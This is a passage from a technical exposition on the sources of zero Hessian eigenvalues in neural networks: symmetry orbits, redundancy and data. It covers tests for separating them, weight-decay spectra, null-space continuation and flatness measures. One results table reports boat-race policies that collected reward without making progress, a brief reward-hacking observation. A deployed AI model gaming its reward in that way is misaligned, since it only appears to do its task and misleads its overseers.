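The t³ model also shows that an identifiable parameter can have a redundancy direction. Zhao and colleagues call parameters identifiable up to a group if the group relates any two parameter settings with the same function. Different values of t give different functions, so t is identifiable even without any symmetry, but it has a redundancy direction at t = 0. For ReLU networks, they report that permutations and rescalings account for all equivalent settings on a set of parameters with positive volume, if the layers never widen or if every layer is wider than the input.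 Other settings can have what they call hidden symmetries.

Arjevani uses a broader notion of symmetry to derive the large null space of an always-active layer. It holds the parameters fixed and transforms the small step δθ, requiring only that the first-order change in the output stay the same. This helps find null directions, but it cannot separate orbit zeros from redundancy zeros. Adding a vector in A to a step never alters the first-order change in the output, so every direction in A would count as a symmetry direction and the redundancy category would be empty.

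### Which inputs count as possible

A depends on what "all inputs" means. A larger set of possible inputs imposes more conditions on v, so A becomes smaller or stays the same, and zeros move from redundancy to data. In the seven-parameter model with a = w₁ = c = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = −1, suppose that all training inputs have x₂ = 0 and |x₁| ≤ 5. The split is then:

| Dead unit's weights (u₁, u₂) | Possible inputs | Orbit | Redundancy | Data |
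|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | the whole plane | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | the whole plane | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (0.1, 0) | x₁ and x₂ between −5 and 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | x₁ between −5 and 5, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The Hessian is the same in all four rows. With u₁ = 0.1, the unit becomes active when x₁ exceeds 10. If such inputs can occur, changing the unit's parameters changes the output on them, except along its rescaling direction, so only that direction remains in A. If they cannot occur, the unit is dead on every possible input. In the last row x₂ is always zero, so even changing w₂ does not affect the output on any possible input.

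In the first row, the derivative with respect to u₁ is zero at every input when u₁ = 0, so u₁ is a redundancy direction. But after a step of size ε in u₁, the unit is active wherever x₁ > 1/ε. Every such step therefore changes the function somewhere if the set of inputs is unbounded, whereas small enough steps have no effect if it is bounded.

The right set of inputs depends on the problem. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a bounded set is natural. If the question is how the network behaves when an input feature first starts to vary, the set must include inputs with that variation.

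### Symmetries that depend on the data

The definition of O excludes symmetries that hold only for particular data. Arjevani distinguishes three groups of parameter transformations, each contained in the next:

- Architectural invariances preserve the output on every input.
- Structural invariances preserve the loss on every possible example, and so include logit shifts.
- Composite invariances preserve the expected loss because the data distribution has a matching symmetry.

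The tangent spaces of their orbits are nested in the same order. O uses the structural group, and under cross-entropy the outputs are the probabilities.

To construct a composite invariance, Arjevani combines a change of inputs with a change of first-layer weights that cancels it. If the input change also preserves the data distribution, the weight change alone preserves the expected loss. In the three-parameter model, replacing x₁ by x₁ + κx₂ alters no training input, because x₂ is always zero there. The weight change that cancels it is

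w₂ → w₂ − κw₁.

The generator is (0, 0, −w₁), so the null direction along the free weight w₂ is tangent to the orbit of a composite invariance. The count still excludes it from the orbit zeros, because the generator lies in T but not in A, and including it in O would violate O ⊆ A.

Zhao and colleagues describe a similar construction for a single training input. In a two-layer network whose hidden activations are never all zero, a change to the second layer can offset any invertible linear change to the first-layer weights and keep the output on that input the same. The offset depends on the input, so the output on other inputs generally changes. When it does, the corresponding null directions are data-null.

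Some composite invariances change individual training outputs while preserving the average loss. An example is rotating the first-layer weights when the inputs and targets are rotationally invariant. If the network fits such a target exactly, ker H = T, so the generator of the rotation cannot change the training outputs to first order. Whether it is a data-null direction then depends on its effect on other inputs.

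The dimension of a symmetry group is a poor guide to how many zero eigenvalues it produces. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of ten ReLU units and two class scores, which has 162 parameters. Under cross-entropy, the loss depends on the final layer only through the difference between its two rows of weights and biases. Transforming the average of the two rows therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the average is shifted by amounts that depend on the other parameters. In Arjevani's description, these transformations form a group of dimension 1,793. They add only 11 dimensions to the orbit, because they change only the 11 entries of the average.

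### Structural and practical non-identifiability

Statistics makes a related distinction between structural and practical non-identifiability. In *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009) call a parameter structurally non-identifiable if it can vary, together with others, without changing any of the quantities that the experiment observes. They illustrate this with a valley along θ₁θ₂ = 10, the same kind of curve as aw₁ = 1 in the three-parameter model. Measuring the same quantities more precisely does not help, so the experiment needs a new kind of measurement. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the likelihood has a unique optimum for it but its confidence region extends to infinity in at least one direction. More or better data can resolve this.

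Structural non-identifiability does not correspond exactly to orbit and redundancy zeros, nor practical non-identifiability to data zeros. The exactly flat direction along w₂ is a data zero, but it has no unique optimum, so it does not meet Raue and colleagues' definition of practical non-identifiability. It behaves more like their structural kind, because only examples with varying x₂ can remove it. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* defines structural identifiability by what continuous, noise-free observations could determine, and practical identifiability by what finite, noisy data determine. Under that definition, whether w₂ is structurally or practically non-identifiable depends on whether the ideal observations include inputs with x₂ ≠ 0, which again depends on which inputs count as possible.

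Low variance in x₂ raises a different problem, because whether the product aw₂ counts as identifiable then depends on the definition. Suppose that x₂ has standard deviation 0.01, the label noise has standard deviation 1, and there are 1,000 examples. The 95 per cent confidence interval for aw₂ then extends about 6.2 on either side of the estimate. The interval is wide but finite, so the product is identifiable under Raue and colleagues' definition. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* instead calls a parameter practically unidentifiable if the likelihood is merely shallow, and acknowledges that the threshold is a choice. A cut-off between near-zero and larger Hessian eigenvalues is similarly arbitrary.

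Practical non-identifiability in the strict sense requires only that the likelihood level off far from the optimum. It can occur with many data points and without a zero eigenvalue. For example, let f(x) = tanh(kx), with training inputs 1 and −1 and targets tanh(3) and −tanh(3), about ±0.995. The unique minimum is k = 3, and the Hessian there is positive, about 0.0001. But as k goes to infinity, the outputs approach ±1, which differ from the targets by only 0.005. If the measurement noise has standard deviation 0.1, the data cannot rule out any larger k. Raue and colleagues therefore fix one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and record how much the fit worsens, instead of relying on the Hessian.

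Applied to a seven-parameter model of a cell-signalling pathway, this method gave completely flat profiles for four parameters. The experiment measured concentrations only in arbitrary units, so multiplying all concentrations in the model by λ and dividing the two measurement scales and one reaction rate by λ leaves the predicted measurements unchanged. This rescaling changes an initial concentration, the two scales and the reaction rate, which are exactly the four parameters with flat profiles. One orbit direction is therefore enough to make all four non-identifiable, and their flat profiles do not imply four zero eigenvalues.

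## Tests that tell the sources apart in a trained network

Likelihood profiles show which parameters the data leave undetermined, but not how many independent null directions there are or where each comes from. To determine both, we need the generators of the known symmetries and the network's Jacobian on the training inputs and on a fresh set of inputs.

### A procedure in four steps

1. Choose the matrix. At a critical point this can be the Hessian H. Elsewhere, use the Gauss–Newton matrix G or the training Jacobian J, which has the same null space as G under squared loss. With softmax cross-entropy, first subtract the mean class score from every class score, so that a logit shift leaves the output unchanged.
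2. Write down the generators of all known symmetries at the current parameters and orthonormalise them. The number of independent vectors is the number of orbit zeros. Check that the chosen matrix maps each of them to zero.
3. Find the null space of the matrix and keep the part perpendicular to the generators. Let N be a matrix whose columns form an orthonormal basis of this part.
4. Compute the Jacobian J′ on fresh, varied inputs and multiply it by N. The rank of J′N is the number of data zeros. Every nonzero vector z with J′Nz = 0 gives a redundancy direction Nz.

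If the fit is not exact, H can have null directions that change the training outputs. They belong to none of the three sources, and applying J to the null directions of H reveals them.

In practice G or J is usually the safer choice, because training rarely reaches a critical point. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) compares two Hessians in four trained recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters each. The first, the Hessian of the training loss, had several hundred negative eigenvalues, and the gradient norm was still between 0.002 and 0.01. The second is the Hessian of a function-matching loss, which is half the mean squared difference between the network's outputs and its outputs at the trained parameters. At those parameters the second Hessian equals G for squared loss, and it had no negative eigenvalues.

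Step 2 also helps find programming errors, even away from critical points. H times a rescaling generator must equal the gradient with the signs of the incoming entries reversed, by the identity of Kunin and colleagues. If it does not, the generator, the gradient or the Hessian product is wrong.

### The seven-parameter model

Take a = w₁ = c = 1, w₂ = u₁ = u₂ = 0 and b = −1 as before. With the parameters in the order a, w₁, w₂, c, u₁, u₂, b, the Jacobian's row for an input (x₁, x₂) is

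(x₁, x₁, x₂, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Every training input has x₂ = 0, so J has rank 1 and a six-dimensional null space. The two rescaling generators, scaled to length one, are (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1)/√2, and J maps both to zero. The unit vectors along w₂, u₁ and u₂, together with q = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1)/√2, span the remaining four dimensions of the null space.

A numerical routine need not return these four vectors. If w₂, u₁ and u₂ stand for the unit vectors along those parameters, an equally valid basis is

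½(w₂ + u₁ + u₂ + q), ½(w₂ + u₁ − u₂ − q), ½(w₂ − u₁ + u₂ − q), ½(w₂ − u₁ − u₂ + q).

The row of J′N for any fresh input is ½x₂(1, 1, 1, 1), so the matrix has rank 1, which gives one data zero and three redundancy zeros. For example, the first of these vectors minus the second is u₂ + q, which changes no output. If we tested the vectors one at a time, we would count four data zeros and no redundancy zeros, because each vector changes the output on the fresh input (1, 1) by ½ per unit step.

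At w₂ = 5, the null direction perpendicular to the linear unit's generator is (−5, 5, −2) in the coordinates a, w₁, w₂. A step along it changes the output by −27x₂, so J′N again has rank 1.

Counting the data zeros does not require N. Their number is the rank of the matrix formed by stacking J and J′, minus the rank of J. Here that gives 2 − 1 = 1.

### The weight-decay test

Another test uses the fact that weight decay preserves some symmetries and breaks others. Add the penalty (β/2)‖θ‖² to the loss L, with β > 0, and train to a new minimum. The Hessian of the penalised loss is H + βI, where H is the Hessian of L at the new minimum. The penalised gradient is zero there, so ∇L = −βθ. Inserting this into the identity Hφ′ + [∂φ′]ᵀ∇L = 0 gives

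(H + βI)φ′ = β(φ′ + [∂φ′]ᵀθ).

Rotations and rescalings have generators of the form φ′ = Aθ for a fixed matrix A, so ∂φ′ = A and the right-hand side is β(A + Aᵀ)θ. For a rotation, Aᵀ = −A, so the eigenvalue stays 0. For a rescaling, A is diagonal with entries 1, −1 and 0, so the right-hand side is 2βφ′ and the eigenvalue is exactly 2β. A logit shift has a constant generator, so ∂φ′ = 0 and the eigenvalue is β. The penalty also gives an eigenvalue of β to any other direction v with Hv = 0 at the new minimum.

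| Direction | Eigenvalue at the new minimum |
|---|---|
| Rotation among the units of a linear layer | 0 |
| Logit shift, or any other direction with Hv = 0 | β |
| Rescaling of a ReLU or linear unit | 2β |

The three-parameter model without w₂ is a simple check. Its penalised loss is ½(aw₁ − 1)² + (β/2)(a² + w₁²). For β < 1, one of its two equivalent minima is at a = w₁ = √(1 − β), where the Hessian is

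| | a | w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 − 2β |
| **w₁** | 1 − 2β | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2 − 2β along (1, 1) and 2β along the rescaling direction (−1, 1). Half of the 2β comes directly from the penalty, and the other half comes from the curvature of L, which is nonzero in this direction because the penalty has moved the parameters away from the exact fit.

A linear hidden layer with h units has both kinds of symmetry. If either weight matrix has rank h, then h(h − 1)/2 of the layer's h² invertible-matrix directions have eigenvalue 0, and the other h(h + 1)/2 have eigenvalue 2β. With h = 10, 45 directions have eigenvalue 0 and 55 have eigenvalue 2β.

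*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) derives the full spectrum for linear networks with weight decay, assuming that the input covariance and the input–output covariance share their singular vectors. It gives 4β where the derivation above gives 2β, because its penalty is β‖θ‖² instead of (β/2)‖θ‖². For a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs that has learned all three singular directions of the data, its formulas give three zeros, six eigenvalues of 4β and nine that depend on the data.

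Their results also show when the value β in the second row of the table does not apply. With one hidden layer and input covariance equal to the identity, the network learns a singular direction only if β is smaller than its singular value. If the singular values are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 and β is 0.4, the network does not learn the third direction. In Ladewig and colleagues' convention, a direction with Hv = 0 would have eigenvalue 2β = 0.8, but the unused hidden dimension gives 2(0.4 − 0.3) = 0.2 and 2(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.4. The unlearned part of the target leaves an error, which adds curvature to L through the residual term R. With two or more hidden layers, these eigenvalues equal 2β because the second-order change in the output then contains a further weight matrix that is zero in the unused dimension.

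β should therefore be small enough that the penalty does not remove anything the network has learned. In the two-weight example, if β exceeds 1, the minimum moves to a = w₁ = 0, where the eigenvalues are β + 1 and β − 1 and the rescaling generator is zero.

Even a small penalty can change which symmetries have a nonzero generator. In the seven-parameter model, the dead unit has no effect on the training loss, so the penalty shrinks all its parameters towards zero. With β = 0.01, two of the Hessian's eigenvalues approach 1.98 and 0.02, and the other five approach 0.01. The dead unit's rescaling generator shrinks to zero with its parameters, so only the linear unit produces an eigenvalue of 2β = 0.02. At the limit, the dead unit's pre-activation is zero on every input and the Hessian does not exist.

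Data and redundancy zeros often both become β, so the test cannot separate them. Some redundancy zeros instead stay at 0. For example, if two ReLU units have incoming weights that are positive multiples of each other, rotating the weights between the two units leaves both the function and the penalty unchanged. This holds only while the units remain parallel, so it is a local symmetry, not a symmetry of the architecture.

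The test does not work for weights that batch normalisation rescales. The gradient of L with respect to those weights w is perpendicular to w, so ∇L = −βθ would require β‖w‖² = 0. The penalised loss therefore has no minimum with nonzero w, and the penalty keeps shrinking the weights.

For ReLU units, the same argument shows that at the new minimum the incoming weights and bias together have the same squared length as the outgoing weights. Ladewig and colleagues use the corresponding matrix condition for linear layers. These conditions are useful checks on convergence. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate, the difference between the two squared lengths decays as e^(−2βt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With β = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1, reducing the difference a thousandfold takes about 350,000 steps.

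If the gradient of the penalised loss has norm ε and the rescaling generator has length 1, we can guarantee only that some eigenvalue lies within ε of 2β. For β = 10⁻⁴, ε should therefore be about 10⁻⁶ or smaller. The penalty must also be part of the loss. AdamW shrinks weights in a separate step, so it generally does not come to rest at critical points of the penalised loss.

### Following null directions over a distance

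Both tests describe a network at one parameter setting. Hessian Null Space Continuation, the method of Huang and colleagues, follows null directions further. It starts from a trained network, called the anchor, and repeats these operations:

- It takes a small step within the span of the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie below a chosen fraction of the largest, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment.
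- It takes a few gradient steps on the function-matching loss, to bring the outputs back towards the anchor's.
- If the loss is still above a ceiling, it rejects the step, shortens the next one and recomputes the null space. It also recomputes the null space periodically.

The user can also steer the walk to increase some quantity φ, such as the difference between the network's hidden activations and the anchor's. Each step then follows (I + G/μ)⁻¹∇φ, which keeps the part of the gradient along eigenvectors of G with eigenvalues well below μ and shrinks the rest.

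Matching the anchor's outputs works better than preserving the training loss. Training leaves a small gradient, so moving along a direction with no curvature can still raise the training loss to first order. Huang and colleagues took 300 steps along the worst such direction from each of four anchors. The training loss rose about tenfold when they tried to preserve it, but stayed within 10 per cent of its starting value when they preserved the outputs.

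They applied the method to several kinds of network:

| Network | Parameters | What the walk preserved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with 64 tanh units, which stores three binary values | 4,611 | outputs | eight stable memory states gave way to a continuous set with eight regions |
| ViT-S/16, an image classifier | 22 million | class scores on 512 images | weights moved by 1.3% of their norm, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%, and features became less like the anchor's than those of an untrained network |
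| Policies for a simple boat-race game | 15,749 | estimated reward | three of ten walks ended in policies that collected reward without making progress |

The boat-race result concerns a weaker constraint than the other two, because many different policies can earn the same reward.

Moving a finite distance along a null direction shows where the loss stops being flat. In the seven-parameter model, a local test finds the loss flat in both u₁ and w₂. But if the training inputs satisfy |x₁| ≤ 5, the dead unit becomes active on some of them once |u₁| exceeds 0.2. Changing w₂ by any amount leaves the training loss unchanged.

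The loss can stay below the ceiling along a direction that is not exactly flat. The earlier pair of tanh units, with output weights ½ and incoming weights 1, is an example. If we move the incoming weights apart, half the squared error on the input x = 1 stays below 0.01, the ceiling Huang and colleagues used for both the recurrent network and ViT-S, until the weights reach about 1.68 and 0.32. To recognise this kind of direction, one has to measure how the loss changes with step length before correcting the outputs.

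The correction also removes only part of the drift. In the recurrent network, with a step size of 0.3, the final training loss was 6.6 times the anchor's without correction and 3.6 times with twelve correction steps. Smaller steps preserved the function better.

Huang and colleagues argue that their solutions go beyond reparameterisations of the anchor, and the direction of the steps supports this for steered walks. If a symmetry does not change φ, its generator is perpendicular to ∇φ. G maps the generator to zero, so the step (I + G/μ)⁻¹∇φ is also perpendicular to it. The invertible-matrix symmetries inside ViT-S's attention heads do not change the features used for steering, so the steps have no component along the orbits of those symmetries.

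This does not determine how much of the movement is along data-null directions. The 512 images and 1,000 class scores give 512,000 equations, so the sample-count bound alone forces about 21.5 million zeros in G. Most of these directions could change the class scores on other images. The five endpoints still made errors on largely the same images as the anchor. A chance-corrected measure of this agreement stayed near 0.8 on four test sets, where 1 would be perfect. This comparison is weaker than step 4, because class scores can change without affecting which images the network classifies correctly.

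The number of images used for matching also affects a result from Huang and colleagues, who trained 75 small convolutional networks and found that the fraction of nearly null directions rose with width and fell with the number of classes. They used 512 images throughout, so the sample-count bound alone gives both trends. In the narrowest networks, it forces 95 per cent of the eigenvalues to be zero with 7 classes, but only 37 per cent with 100. In the widest networks with 100 classes, it forces 98 per cent to be zero. Repeating the measurement with more images would show how much of these trends comes from the networks themselves.

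### Thresholds and rounding

Rounding turns exact zeros into small nonzero numbers, so every numerical rank depends on a threshold. In the recurrent networks, the eigenvalues fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap. The median number below various thresholds was:

| Threshold, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues below it | Share of the 4,611 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% |
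| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% |

These numbers measure how many directions have little effect at a chosen tolerance, not how many eigenvalues are exactly zero.

The known generators can be used to estimate the rounding error. J should map each generator φ′ to zero, so if φ′ has length 1, the computed |Jφ′| measures the error. If |Jv| is a thousand times larger for some other unit vector v, rounding is unlikely to explain it.

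Computing the singular values of J is better than computing the eigenvalues of G, because the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values. In the three-parameter model with a = w₁ = 1 and x₂ of standard deviation 10⁻⁴, the smaller nonzero singular value of J is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ times the larger, while the corresponding ratio for G is 5 × 10⁻⁹. In a large matrix that mixes many coordinates, single precision, with about seven significant digits, can usually resolve the ratio for J but not the one for G.

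A relative threshold can also give different counts of zero eigenvalues at two parameter settings that compute the same function. If x₂ has standard deviation 0.01, the ratio of the two positive eigenvalues is 5 × 10⁻⁵ at a = w₁ = 1, but 10⁻¹² at a = 0.01 and w₁ = 100. A threshold of 10⁻⁷ would classify the smaller eigenvalue as zero only at the second setting. Rescaling every ReLU unit before the test, so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, removes this ambiguity.

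### Iterative eigenvalue solvers

A full decomposition is possible only for small networks. For ViT-S, the Hessian alone would occupy 1.9 petabytes. Huang and colleagues use LOBPCG, an iterative solver that starts with a block of k vectors and repeatedly lowers the curvature along them. It uses only Hessian-vector products, so for ViT-S with k = 64 it takes 5.6 gigabytes of memory. They checked it against a full decomposition on the recurrent network, where the full decomposition took 10 seconds and LOBPCG took 39.

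LOBPCG finds the lowest eigenvalues, not those closest to zero. If we apply it to the Hessian of the training loss, it converges first to the most negative eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors are not null directions. G has no negative eigenvalues, so its lowest eigenvalues are also the ones closest to zero.

A vector can also have low curvature without being close to the null space. A unit vector with a component of 0.001 along the sharpest eigenvector and the rest in the null space has curvature of only 10⁻⁶ times the largest eigenvalue. In step 4, that small component could change the outputs on fresh inputs and make a redundancy direction look data-null. One can check for this by comparing |Jv| on the training inputs with |J′v| on the fresh ones.

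Even if the solver converges perfectly, 64 vectors are a tiny sample of a null space with more than 21 million dimensions. Their product with J′ has rank at most 64, so they can show that data-null directions exist but not how many there are. To estimate the number, one can draw random vectors z with independent entries of 1 and −1 and average

zᵀ(I + JᵀJ/μ)⁻¹z.

The expected value is the sum of 1/(1 + λᵢ/μ) over the eigenvalues λᵢ of JᵀJ. Each eigenvalue far below μ contributes almost 1, and each one far above it contributes almost 0. If we repeat the calculation with the fresh inputs added to the training inputs, the drop in the sum estimates the number of data zeros at the threshold μ.

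### Symmetries missing from the list

If step 2 misses a generator, step 4 counts its direction as redundancy, because moving along that direction does not change any output. Such symmetries are easy to overlook. In Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks, each hidden unit has one bias for the external input and another for the recurrent connections. Only their sum affects the unit, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount is a symmetry for any data. This gives 64 exact zero eigenvalues, even though tanh units have no rescaling symmetry.

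We can search for missing symmetries by computing the Jacobian's rank at random parameters on many varied inputs. Redundancies that require special weights, such as identical tanh units, disappear at random parameters, but symmetries remain. The seven-parameter model has rank 5 at generic parameters, which leaves the two rescaling zeros. If there are more zeros than known generators, a symmetry may be missing from the list. In ReLU networks, the extra zeros can also come from units that are dead or always active across a region of parameter space. The weight-decay test gives further evidence, because an eigenvalue that stays at 2β as β varies may belong to an unlisted rescaling.

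Testing each layer separately can hide symmetries because, as Arjevani notes, transformations that couple adjacent layers need not remain symmetries when restricted to a single layer. In the three-parameter model at an exact fit, the Hessian block for w₁ and w₂ is diagonal with entries a² and 0. The data-induced zero remains, but the rescaling zero is missing because rescaling also changes a.

### Too narrow a set of fresh inputs

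Step 4 can miss data zeros if the fresh inputs do not vary enough. In the seven-parameter model, new inputs from the training distribution all have x₂ = 0, so J′N is zero and all four remaining directions look redundant, no matter how many inputs we use.

Different parts of the network may need different inputs. With u₁ = 0.1 and the whole plane as possible inputs, the model has four data zeros, so J′N needs at least four rows. If every input has x₁ > 10, the rank of J′N is at most 3, because the second unit is active on all of them and a change in u₂ can cancel a change in w₂. Adding one input with x₁ < 10 and x₂ ≠ 0 separates the two changes, because the second unit is off for that input.

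A sensible check is to add inputs until the rank stops rising, then try a different kind of input. All inputs should be ones that could occur in the application. For ViT-S, the sample-count bound forces some zeros when there are fewer than about 22,000 images.

At the ends of the walks, the recurrent networks still had an accuracy of at least 0.99 on ordinary trials. But when Huang and colleagues weakened the input pulses, two of the three endpoints failed before the anchor did. When they strengthened the pulses, only the endpoint of the unsteered walk got worse. In ViT-S, matching the outputs on more images better preserved accuracy on images outside the matching set.

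### Missing boundary terms in ReLU networks

As the average of ReLU(x − w) showed, automatic differentiation can omit part of the Hessian of an expected loss. For the incoming weights w of a unit in the first layer with outgoing weight a, the missing part is

a·E[ℓ′δ(w·x)xxᵀ],

where x includes a constant 1 for the bias. The Dirac delta δ restricts the average to inputs on the unit's boundary, where its pre-activation is zero.

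The missing term can make a redundancy direction look flat when it is not. Take two identical ReLU units with output weights ½, incoming weights 1 and biases 0. Let the input x be standard normal, and let e be the mean error at x = 0. If we raise one bias by ε and lower the other by ε, the output changes only for inputs between −ε and ε. The resulting change in the expected loss is approximately

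½ · 0.40e · ε².

The second derivative along this direction is therefore about 0.40e, but automatic differentiation returns zero. If e is negative, the direction has negative curvature.

The same curvature appears in a finite sample only when the step is large enough. With 1,000 inputs, on average fewer than one lies between −0.001 and 0.001, but about 80 lie between −0.1 and 0.1. To detect curvature terms that automatic differentiation misses, one can compute the gradient at θ + εv and θ − εv, divide the difference by 2ε, and compare the result with Hv from automatic differentiation. The step must be large enough for many inputs to cross a boundary, but small enough that the rest of the curvature hardly changes.

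For a finite data set, the gradient jumps whenever a parameter change moves an input across a boundary. Arjevani therefore uses generalised derivatives, which allow the Hessian to have singular components at those parameter settings. G has no boundary terms, so steps 1 to 4, if they use G or J, require only that no input lies exactly on a boundary.

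## What each source does to the trace and to claims about flat minima

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, so a zero eigenvalue adds nothing to it, whatever its source. The sources still affect the trace indirectly. Moving along a symmetry orbit changes the positive eigenvalues, new data can turn a data-induced zero into a positive eigenvalue, and splitting a unit into copies changes how much curvature it contributes. These effects matter because the trace and the largest eigenvalue are common measures of flatness, and many authors expect flat minima to generalise (predict well on new data).

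The trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian both measure how much the loss rises when the parameters move slightly away from a minimum. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to every parameter raises the loss on average by about ½ρ² times the trace. A step of length ρ raises it by at most about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue.

### One function, many traces

At every exact fit of the three-parameter model, the Hessian has trace a² + w₁², which is 2 at a = w₁ = 1. With w₂ = 0, moving along the rescaling orbit to a = 10 and w₁ = 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but raises the trace to 100.01. The trace is also the largest eigenvalue, since the other two are zero.

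In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) built a general objection on this effect. They multiply all first-layer weights of a ReLU network by α > 0 and divide all second-layer weights by α. Differentiating the invariance of the loss twice gives the Hessian at the new setting θ′:

H(θ′) = D H(θ) D,

where D is diagonal, with entries 1/α for the first layer and α for the second. D is invertible, so the rank stays the same. But the first-layer diagonal entries of H grow by a factor of 1/α², and the second-layer ones by α². If H is not zero at a minimum, at least one diagonal entry is positive, and a suitable α makes it as large as we like. The largest eigenvalue and the trace are at least as large as that entry.

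In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen value.

The objection also applies to measures that do not use the Hessian, such as the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. In the three-parameter model, the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.011 around a = w₁ = 1, but about 0.5 around a = 10 and w₁ = 0.1, where a step of that size can double w₁ or reduce it to zero. Dinh and colleagues could not find the same problem when the search for the highest loss is limited to a random subspace.

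Another measure is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its minimum value. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so it cannot rank minima. In the (a, w₁) plane of the three-parameter model, the region lies between two hyperbolas, and its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√(2ε)·ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. The unconstrained weight w₂ would make the volume infinite even without the symmetry.

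These results show that a minimum can generalise well without being flat, because every good minimum has arbitrarily sharp equivalents. But a sharp minimum does not always have arbitrarily flat equivalents. On the orbit aw₁ = 1, the trace is a² + w₁², which is at least 2. For a product of K weights equal to 1, the trace is the sum of 1/xᵢ², which is at least K. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses a product of this kind to explain why its lower bound on the largest eigenvalue grows with depth. The lowest trace on an orbit could therefore still be related to generalisation.

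Training also cannot settle at every point of an orbit. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD) close to an exact fit. There, one step multiplies a small displacement from the minimum by I − ηA, where η is the learning rate and A is the batch average of the matrices ∇f∇fᵀ. If the expected squared length of the displacement does not grow in any direction, then

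trace ≤ 2B/η,

where B is the batch size. Miyagawa proves this for a version of SGD that runs on the space of orbits, but the same steps bound the ordinary trace under ordinary SGD. With η = 0.1 and B = 1, the limit is 20, which excludes a = 10 and w₁ = 0.1 but allows a = w₁ = 1.

Null directions do not affect this limit. If v changes no training output to first order, then Av = 0, and a step leaves a displacement along v unchanged. Stability therefore limits the size of the positive eigenvalues but does not favour minima with more zero eigenvalues. Miyagawa checked the bound on a network with ten ReLU units and 25 training examples, for 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size. All 11 stable combinations satisfied it, as the theorem requires.

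### Measures that do not change along an orbit

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to use the lowest trace on the orbit, as *Minimum sharpness* (2021) does for rescaling. If the diagonal entries of H sum to P for a unit's incoming weights and to Q for its outgoing weights, rescaling the unit by c changes their total to P/c² + Qc², whose minimum over c is 2√(PQ). In the three-parameter model, this gives 2 for every setting on the orbit. Null directions do not affect the minimum, because rescaling preserves the rank and zero eigenvalues add nothing to the trace.

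Another reply is to state how one measures lengths in parameter space. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, do this with a metric, a positive definite matrix S that may depend on the parameters. The squared length of a step v is vᵀSv. They replace H with S⁻¹H and prove that its trace, determinant and eigenvalues at a minimum do not depend on the coordinates. For example, replacing a with b = a/100 raises the ordinary trace at a = w₁ = 1 from 2 to 10,001. But a unit step in b is a step of 100 in a, so the metric's entry for this parameter rises from 1 to 100² = 10,000, and the trace of S⁻¹H stays at 2.

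This answers a different objection by Dinh and colleagues, that a change of variables can make any minimum look flat or sharp. It does not by itself solve the problem of symmetry, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. Rescaling moves the parameters to another point instead of giving the same point new coordinates. If S is the identity matrix at both points, the two traces are still 2 and 100.01.

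To make the measure constant along the orbit, the metric has to change along it in the same way as the Hessian, so that S(θ′) = D S(θ) D. Then

S(θ′)⁻¹H(θ′) = D⁻¹ [S(θ)⁻¹H(θ)] D,

which has the same eigenvalues as S(θ)⁻¹H(θ). One such metric measures the change in each weight relative to the weight's size, so its diagonal entries are 1/a², 1/w₁² and 1/w₂². *ASAM* (2021) uses the same idea for what it calls adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss when a normalisation operator scales the allowed changes to the weights.

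Several metrics meet this condition, and they treat data-null directions differently. The table compares them at w₂ = 0, first with no variance in the input feature x₂ and then with a variance of s² = 1. "Relative to each weight" is the metric just described, with zero weights held fixed. "Relative to each weight vector" divides changes in w₁ and w₂ by the length of the vector (w₁, w₂), and changes in a by |a|.

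| Measure | a = w₁ = 1, s = 0 | a = 10, w₁ = 0.1, s = 0 | a = w₁ = 1, s = 1 | a = 10, w₁ = 0.1, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 | 3 | 200.01 |
| Lowest trace on the orbit | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Trace of S⁻¹H, relative to each weight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trace of S⁻¹H, relative to each weight vector | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last three measures are constant along the orbit, but measuring changes relative to each weight hides the new curvature along w₂ because w₂ is zero. The last measure can rise even when the Hessian doesn't change. If s = 0, for example, raising w₂ from 0 to 5 at a = w₁ = 1 raises it from 2 to 27. The rise comes entirely from the metric, which in effect penalizes large weights even in directions the data don't constrain.

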